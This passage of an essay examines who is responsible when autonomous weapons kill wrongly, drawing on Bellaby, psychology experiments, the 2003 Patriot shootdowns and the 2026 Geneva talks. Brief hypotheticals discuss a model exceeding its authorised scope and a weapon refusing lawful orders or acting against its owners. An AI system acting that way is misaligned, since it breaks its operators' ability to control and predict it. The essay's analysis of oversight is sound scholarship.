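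Some philosophers propose that commanders accept responsibility in advance. That would warn a commander that she might have to answer for such deaths, but it wouldn't give her more control over them. The control that matters is over the decision to use the weapon. Baum and colleagues conclude that if people can't properly oversee a system, they shouldn't deploy it yet. This gives Bellaby a better argument than the complaint about unfairness. If no available precaution would make the module safe enough in farming districts, then sending it there is wrong, and it is fair to blame the people who sent it. But this argument only rules out particular weapons in particular places, and Bellaby wanted to rule out all autonomous weapons.

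Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person overseeing one or more agents, and say that cases where several people share the oversight would need further work. An army is such a case, since it involves at least the four people in the table.

### Training and upbringing

Bellaby argues that a trained machine is not a moral agent, because its makers built limits into it. Armies condition soldiers too, but he replies that a soldier can always refuse an order, and that conditioning isn't part of a soldier's being in the way that code is part of a machine.

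People don't choose their first values either. A woman who grows up in a pacifist family may later decide that some wars are just, but she uses other values to decide, and those also came from somewhere. Bellaby notices the same problem with machines, which need some standard to judge a principle by before they can revise it. A machine with real autonomy must be able to revise that standard too, which requires another standard, and so on without end. No human has ever completed that process, so if autonomy requires it, nobody is autonomous. If autonomy only requires questioning some of one's values in the light of others, a machine might be able to do it.

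Bellaby could answer that some things, such as staying alive, matter to people simply because they are human, and that their reflection can begin there, whereas someone has to program a machine to value anything. This difference is serious, but it raises a separate question about whether anything matters to the machine, rather than whether its code limits it. That argument is closer to Sparrow's point that punishing a machine is pointless unless it can suffer.

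Another difference is how precisely people can shape a child or a machine. Parents influence their children a great deal, but they can't specify whom the children will be willing to kill. If an army could brainwash a recruit so thoroughly that he never questioned a certain kind of order, we would blame him less and the army more. Weapon designers try to get that kind of control over a machine. They come close with a system like Arkin's governor, whose rules people wrote by hand. They have much less control over a large trained network, which developers often have to test to find out what it has learned.

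Bellaby may well be right that trained machines aren't moral agents, though the limits in their code aren't the best reason to think so. Whether they are matters less than he suggests, because on his own account one agent's responsibility doesn't lessen another's. If the drone that killed the farmers were a moral agent, its guilt wouldn't reduce the commander's. We already judge human subordinates and their superiors this way. Steven Green was fully to blame for his crimes in Iraq, and the superiors who kept him on duty were also to blame.

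### A weapon that disobeys

Bellaby accepts that soldiers should refuse unjustified orders. Armies use soldiers who can disobey, so the ability to disobey can't by itself make a weapon useless. A machine that refused an order to bomb a hospital would save the patients and keep its commander from committing a war crime. Such refusals would be especially valuable if Arkin was right, in a passage quoted by French and Lindsay, that it is unrealistic to expect normal human beings to keep to the laws of war amid the horror of a battlefield.

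A machine that disobeys by refusing to fire is much less dangerous than one that disobeys by firing at something else, and Arkin's governor can refuse even though it can't revise its principles. An army could also let a machine reason as freely as it liked but give it no power except to withhold permission to fire. Such a machine couldn't attack its owners, whatever it concluded. Bellaby might say that it wouldn't be autonomous, but a judge can think for herself without having a police force.

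Refusing can do harm, though. Suppose the gun that protects a warship counted all lives equally and found more people aboard the attacking aircraft than aboard the ship. If it refused to fire, the crew might die. Human soldiers also refuse orders, but their commanders can roughly anticipate when, because soldiers and commanders share much of the same moral outlook. A machine that had rewritten its principles might refuse lawful orders for reasons that nobody understood. Bellaby's objection works well against a machine like that, but not against one that reliably refuses a known class of unlawful orders and obeys the rest.

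Machines can also be unpredictable, as dice are, or go beyond their instructions without having any moral autonomy. Suppose a company tests a new general-purpose model and finds that it doesn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. That wouldn't be evidence that the model had examined its principles and rejected them. A system can exceed its authority because it pursues a task too single-mindedly, or because it was poorly trained on its limits.

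Bellaby's division of machines assumes that one without autonomy stays within the bounds of its programming, but a trained system can behave in ways its developers meant to rule out. Such a weapon could have the drawbacks of both his machines, since people would have to answer for everything it did and it might still act against them. They would still have one important kind of control, though, because they could test the weapon and decide not to use it.

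### How people blame a pilot and a drone

Bellaby worries that a learning machine will create the illusion that it made the decision, so that its users feel protected from responsibility. Experiments can test whether people do see it that way.

Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people about a military dilemma in three surveys, published as *AI in the Sky* (2019). Depending on the version, a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an artificial intelligence agent had to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound. Launching risked killing a child, while cancelling the strike to protect the child risked a terrorist attack. More participants were comfortable making moral judgments about the artificial intelligence (72%) than about the drone (51%). Those who were comfortable applied the same standard to the machines as to the pilot, and more than 80% said the missile should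 be launched.

However, the difference in how they blamed pilots and machines depended on whether the strike went ahead. Malle and colleagues think this is because people see a pilot as part of a military chain of command that can justify his decision to launch, and less readily see a machine that way. Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, summarise several such studies and likewise find that many people judge machines morally and expect the same decisions from them as from humans.

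These results give Bellaby's worry some support, because many people will blame a machine. But almost half the participants weren't comfortable judging the drone, which suggests that they saw it more as a tool. The surveys also compared the pilot with the machines. To find out whether a machine draws blame away from its commander, researchers would also have to ask about the commander.

Studies disagree on how people judge the decisions of other machines, as *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) notes. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants generally saw less moral agency in a driverless car's software than in a human driver. The researchers suggest that people could therefore condemn the software more strongly, since they may assume it can only do what its programmers told it to. Bellaby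 roughly shares that assumption about such machines, but he would condemn the people behind them instead.

### The feeling of giving an order

Psychologists have also studied how responsible people feel when they order someone else to hurt a person. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, tested 36 women in groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys. One gave the victim a real, painful electric shock and earned the agent five cents, and the other did nothing to the victim. In some rounds the agent decided for herself while the commander watched. In others the commander told her which key to press, and both earned the money.

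The participants rated how responsible they had felt and estimated the delay between the agent's keypress and a tone that followed 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. People tend to judge this delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so psychologists take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an action.

| Role | Felt responsibility | Average estimated delay |
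|---|---|---|
| Agent, deciding freely | 89% | 437 ms |
| Agent, following orders | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander, giving orders | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Commander, only watching | Not reported | 475 ms |

Agents felt much less responsible when following orders, and they estimated the delay to be longer. Commanders' estimates were practically the same whether they gave the orders or just watched. By this measure, the sense of agency that the agents lost did not pass to the commanders. Similarly, *Action and perception in social contexts* (2014), an earlier study of leaders and followers, found that leaders' time estimates linked them to the action they prompted a follower to take, but not to its effect.

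Yet the commanders said they felt highly responsible. Caspar and colleagues suggest that the commanders may have said so because they knew they should. Estimates of a delay of a fraction of a second may also miss what matters about responsibility. A commander who gives an order on Monday for an attack on Friday may feel very guilty on Saturday, and such estimates would not show it.

In a second experiment, 33 other women gave their orders by pressing a key. When the order always reached the agent correctly, commanders rated their responsibility at 90%. When a computer scrambled the orders, so that the agent received the intended one only half the time, the rating fell to 64%. When the order arrived correctly but the agent was free to ignore it, the rating fell to 42%. Unpredictability weakened the commanders' feeling of responsibility, as Bellaby would expect, but another person's freedom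 to choose weakened it more. If this carries over to weapons, a commander might feel less responsible for a module she thinks exercises judgment than for one she thinks is merely unreliable.

The evidence that giving orders makes people crueller is weak. In the first experiment, participants chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, 31.6 against 29.2 out of 60. In the second, they chose fewer as commanders, 31.3 against 36.3. Caspar and colleagues suspect the result reversed because victims in the second experiment couldn't tell whether the agent or the commander had decided, so agents could hide behind the commander. An operator might hide behind a module in the same way if the victims' families couldn't find out who had decided what.

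### Commanding a robot

Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, replaced the human agent with a robot in some rounds. Participants told either a person or the robot whether to shock someone in another room, and watched the victim's hand twitch on a screen. In other rounds they had to pass on the experimenter's orders to a human agent. They rated their responsibility as follows:

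| Participant's role | First experiment (40 people) | Second experiment (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Commanding a robot | 82% | 86.2% |
| Commanding a person | 81% | 75.6% |
| Passing on someone else's order to a person | 56.2% | 55.8% |

People felt at least as responsible when they commanded the robot as when they commanded a person, and clearly more responsible in the second experiment. They ordered about the same number of shocks either way. One measure of brain activity showed a stronger response to the victim's pain when the robot gave the shock, but estimates of the delay showed no difference in the sense of agency.

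These results count against the idea that merely putting a machine between a commander and a victim weakens the commander's sense of responsibility. But the robot only pressed the button the participant had chosen, while Bellaby is concerned about machines that take over the choice of target.

In each experiment, ten of the people who passed on orders also sometimes refused to pass on an order to give a shock, which the robot could not do. Every person in a chain of command might object to an order, and an obedient machine removes at least one of those people.

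*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Bellaby's case. Military cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk to others. They worked alone in one block of trials, with an aggressive AI in another, and with a cautious AI in a third. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. Their implicit sense of agency, however, was higher in the morally difficult trials.

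Bellaby feared this drop in felt responsibility, and it happened even though the cadets made the final decision themselves. But the cadets weren't killing anyone, and their machines only gave advice. An experiment closer to his argument would let the machine choose the target and then ask the person who sent it how responsible she felt. A related problem is that operators readily trust what a machine tells them about a target.

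## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the law of command responsibility

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers twice trusted incorrect classifications by Patriot, the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft, and killed three airmen on their own side. A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers, and a control station where a small crew watches for threats on a screen. An operator must authorise firing in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

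The army psychologist John Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its software handled ambiguous cases poorly. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, and after the 1991 Gulf War the army came to rely on the automatic mode.

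### A Tornado on its way home

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

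The British board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't show (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The Patriot battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

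The Patriot crew could also have waited. The Tornado's flight path was changing, and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the army had trained its crews to fire early and trust the system.

The board listed eight contributory factors. It didn't assign them to particular people, but its findings suggest who could have done something about each:

| Contributory factor | Who was best placed to change it |
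|---|---|
| Classification criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world | The people who programmed Patriot |
| Rules of engagement that didn't protect a misclassified aircraft | Senior commanders |
| Doctrine and training that favoured firing early | The army |
| A battery working without full communications | The officers who deployed it |
| Missing IFF codes | The battery and its headquarters |
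| The fault in the Tornado's IFF | The RAF and the equipment's designers |
| Return routes planned without regard to the Patriot batteries | Airspace planners |
| Misleading instructions about flying without IFF | Whoever wrote the aircrew's orders |

The soldiers who fired contributed to at most one of the eight factors. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF, which is only one of those factors. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

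### An order that fired the missiles

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at any target before Patriot fired. The batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could no longer fire by itself, but as soon as someone returned a launcher to ready, it would attack any track it had classified as a ballistic missile.

On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a track for a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but in automatic mode his order had the same effect as an order to fire. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

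Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the centre ordered the launch. Hawley had also described it as a misclassified aircraft in an earlier report. The accounts disagree about what the radar was tracking and what the order was, two of the main facts a court would need.

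In *Blue On Blue*, the reporter Robert Riggs (2004) cites unnamed army sources who said the symbol on the crew's screen had a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact point on their own battery. The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles further south, another battery received an order to fire at the F/A-18 flying with White's. Its officers had more time, checked the flight data and held fire.

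So people could catch the error if they had time and were willing to delay carrying out an order. The next day, the battery that had shot White down had lost contact with headquarters, and its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had authority to fire, but its commanders had also become wary and didn't believe the screen. Riggs's sources thought the tracks were friendly aircraft.

An army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight. It's unclear whether the army issued it, and Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Yet NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigation had also found that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The public summary didn't say which ones. White's father said he didn't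 hold the soldiers responsible. He was angrier that the army hadn't warned pilots about Patriot's false tracks.

### Why the crews believed the screen

Automation bias is psychologists' term for unwarranted reliance on a machine. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found a lot of it in the army's Patriot units and traced it to decisions that other people had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training didn't cover this and consisted largely of routine drills. For 12 years the army had also trained the responsible officers mainly on ballistic missiles, and their skill at keeping track of everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

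A general who asked Hawley for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and telling them to be more vigilant doesn't help much.

The numbers were also against them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi missile attacks on areas that Patriot defended. Suppose that Patriot recognised all nine missiles and mistook just 1 friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would then produce nine correct alarms and

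41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1

false ones, so about 31% of its alarms would be false (4.1 ÷ 13.1). These error rates are invented, but in the real war 2 of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. A crew could be right to think that the system hardly ever misclassifies an aircraft and still be wrong to trust an alarm.

Both crews had some power to intervene. Hawley concluded from 35 years with Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

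### Adding a moral reasoning module

Patriot classified what its radar detected but made no moral judgments. People had decided beforehand what the crews could fire at. Suppose the army had added a module like the one that approved the attack on the four farmers, and let it block any launch.

In the Tornado case, the module would have received the same information as the crew, that an anti-radiation missile was approaching and hadn't answered the IFF query. Shooting down a missile kills nobody and may save the crew, so almost any moral theory would allow it. Arkin's governor would probably have allowed the shot as well, since the software identified the target with high confidence and predicted no civilian harm.

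The module might have done better if Patriot had reported its uncertainty. Let p be the probability that the track is an aircraft with two people in it, and suppose that a real missile would kill one person on the ground on average. Firing then costs fewer expected lives than holding fire if

2p < 1 × (1 − p), or p < 1/3

If Patriot had put p at 0.4, the module would have blocked the launch. The moral part of this calculation is easy, but getting p right is difficult because it requires better identification and knowledge of which missiles Iraq had. A module could also have recommended waiting a few more seconds, which might well have saved the Tornado, but its designers would have had to reject the army's doctrine of firing early.

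In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley's account is right, the module would have approved an attack on a missile that didn't exist. It could have helped if, like Arkin's governor, it had required someone to explicitly authorise force before it evaluated an attack. The tactical director would then have discovered that "ready" meant "fire", although a confirmation button would have done the same.

The module's approval could have made the crews more confident than they should have been. Central Command described something similar on 2 April, when agreement between the batteries and the command centre made everyone more confident that the missile was real. Suppose the odds of a missile are 1 to 50 before any report, and that a report is 20 times as likely when there is a missile as when there isn't. One report raises the odds to 20 to 50, a probability of about 29%. A second, independent report would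 raise them to 400 to 50, or about 89%. But if the module only repeats the classifier's output, the probability stays at 29%, even though the soldiers see two reports that agree.

The inquiry would have gained a record of what the module received and approved. That would have been useful, because Riggs says none of the data recorders in the battalion that killed White were working, and the Defense Science Board found that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. But working recorders would have provided enough data without the module. The investigators would also have had to ask who built the module, who tested it, and who decided that it could accept Patriot's classifications without checking them.

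### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zones collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), applies the idea to accidents in which people blame someone who had little control over an automated system. In these accidents, the nearest person protects the system's reputation by absorbing the blame, "accidentally or intentionally", in the words of EPIC, an ethnography organisation that hosted Elish.

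The proposed reprimand of the tactical director fits this idea well. He gave an ambiguous order, but other people had designed a system that treated getting ready as permission to fire, and had left it in automatic mode after it killed two men. The Tornado's crew fits the idea even better. Other Patriot units first heard that the dead airmen were at fault, and news reports said that they had failed to switch on their IFF. The British board later concluded that the navigator hadn't switched it off, either by accident or on purpose.

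But the formal outcome was nearly the opposite of what Elish describes. No crew member was prosecuted, and officials blamed equipment, rules and training. That was fairer to the soldiers, but protecting operators from unfair blame doesn't by itself move the blame to anyone else. No named programmer, trainer or general had to answer in public for the broad criteria or the missing warnings.

The idea also shouldn't excuse an operator who has real control. If one of the crew had seen the aircraft's speed and ignored it despite having time to stop the launch, it would have been fair to blame that person.

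### Lavender and the twenty-second check

Patriot crews had to hurry because a missile might be about to hit them. Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza had no such reason to hurry, if an April 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 is right. He wrote that an AI system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

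The Israeli army disputed this. It said it didn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon on either account, because people approve the attacks. The dispute is about how much their approval adds. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 180 names in an hour, and with an error rate of 10%, about 18 would be wrong. He would review all 180 and might catch almost none of the mistakes. If the army is right about its procedures, the analysts' examinations should have left records that an investigator could check.

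### When the subordinate is a machine

The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander criminally liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished.

Suppose a human pilot bombs surrendering soldiers on three missions. His commander reads the reports and sends him out again, and he does it a fourth time. Under the law of command responsibility, she is liable for failing to stop him. If an autonomous aircraft replaced the pilot, she would still have the reports and still have control, perhaps more of it, because she could ground the aircraft. But a war crime requires a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act, so the aircraft can't commit one. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander isn't liable under this law. The duty to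 punish doesn't make sense either, since no court can try an aircraft.

A legislature could amend the rule to cover machines that do what would be a crime if a person did it. The amendment would need careful wording, because a person's guilt depends on what they believed. The Patriot crews honestly thought they were shooting at missiles, so regardless of the system's automation, they committed no war crime and their commanders couldn't have been liable for one.

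### Direct liability, states and manufacturers

The commander of the autonomous aircraft could be guilty of a crime of her own. If she sends it out to kill prisoners, she is responsible just as she would be with any other weapon. The case is harder if she only knows that it might kill them. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and knowing that a result will happen "in the ordinary course of events" can be enough. She would probably meet that standard if she knew the aircraft had bombed every surrendering unit it met. She probably wouldn't if she knew it made a wrongful attack 1 time in 500, even if a long campaign made some such attacks almost certain.

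Other laws apply more broadly. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, and military law in many countries punishes neglect of duty. These offences fit a commander who ignored a test report better than murder does, though they may seem too minor for the harm.

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. This suits a failure with eight contributing factors, because no one has to prove that a particular person had a guilty mind. But the claim usually belongs to another state, which may prefer not to make it, and no one is imprisoned. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting legal liability.

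Some of those families had also sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the claims arose from combat. American law also often protects a manufacturer that followed government-approved specifications and warned the government of known dangers. Product liability works best when a product fails to do what its maker promised, but Patriot's software applied its criteria for anti-radiation missiles as written, even though they were much too broad for Iraq.

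### Whether existing law is enough

Some lawyers and governments think the law already covers autonomous weapons. Schmitt argued in his reply to Human Rights Watch that people remain responsible when a machine chooses the target, since somebody still programs the weapon and somebody decides to use it. States must already review new weapons for legality, and attackers must take feasible precautions. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and that each state should decide what form human control takes.

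The law gives a court a starting point, and some of the remaining gaps aren't specific to machines. No treaty could have made the Patriot crews guilty of murder, and none should have. Armies can also correct themselves without new law. After White's death, for example, the US Air Force stopped letting Patriot batteries fire without its permission.

Existing law doesn't specify how well someone must understand a weapon before using it. Whether a commander "should have known" that an aircraft would bomb prisoners depends on what test results she had to read and what limits she had to set. Specific duties would make it much easier to prove what she should have known, and she would know in advance what was expected of her. This seems to me a stronger reason for new rules than the claim that nobody is responsible now.

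The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", realistic testing, training, and controls that operators can readily understand. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. But the directive exempts some supervised weapons from this review if they defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption would probably have covered some uses of Patriot.

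"Appropriate" is a flexible word. Hawley recalls that air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". The directive's requirements on training and design are more useful because an inspector could check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for oversight are mostly fixed once an army fields a weapon, and proposes certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot case supports that argument, since the crew had only a minute to decide once the Tornado appeared on the screen.

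### What the Geneva talks kept and cut

A group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, spent three years in Geneva working on rules for autonomous weapons. One of its drafts, the *Rolling text* (2025), defined these weapons much as the Pentagon does, and Patriot in automatic mode seems to fit the definition. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists a full draft of the final report from 7 July 2026 and a revised one from 3 September. The group adopted the report by consensus at a meeting that began on 4 September and ran past midnight.

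The Dutch chair presented the result to diplomats the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the session. The text requires human judgment and control to ensure that these weapons comply with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people are to exercise both. It includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and to address responsibility and accountability. People must also be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

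The requirement may be weaker than it sounds. Türkiye said in another United Nations transcript that it understood the references to control and human judgment not to create a new legal standard or require "constant direct human control". On that reading, a state could keep a system like Patriot in automatic mode and cite the person at the console as evidence that it met the requirement.

The July draft had included more requirements than the final one. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), one paragraph set out practical measures for human judgment and control, and another required the weapons to work in predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable ways. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed the references to all four qualities, as well as to ethics and to design and development. It says that Russia and the United States, among others,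 insisted on changes that weakened the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The text still partly covers predictability by requiring people to understand a weapon's expected effects. Dropping the requirements for traceability and explainability matters more for accountability. A commander might satisfy the remaining text by understanding roughly what her aircraft will do, while investigators might still be unable to find out why it bombed a particular column. The shootdown of Nathan White shows how much an investigation can depend on a working recorder. Cutting the language on design also matters, because so many of the causes of the two shootdowns were in place before the crews began work. States can still require all of these things in their own laws and contracts.

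The experts asked the treaty's November review conference to endorse their text and decide what should happen next. The conference didn't begin negotiating a binding treaty, although Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 95 countries in favour of one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the demand to adopt binding rules soon, according to the Greek outlet Infocom, and the conference needed the consent of all 128 parties. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from formally reviewing the existing convention, as Anews reported.

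Instead, the governments gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. It is to continue developing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and to recommend in 2028 whether that instrument should be legally binding.
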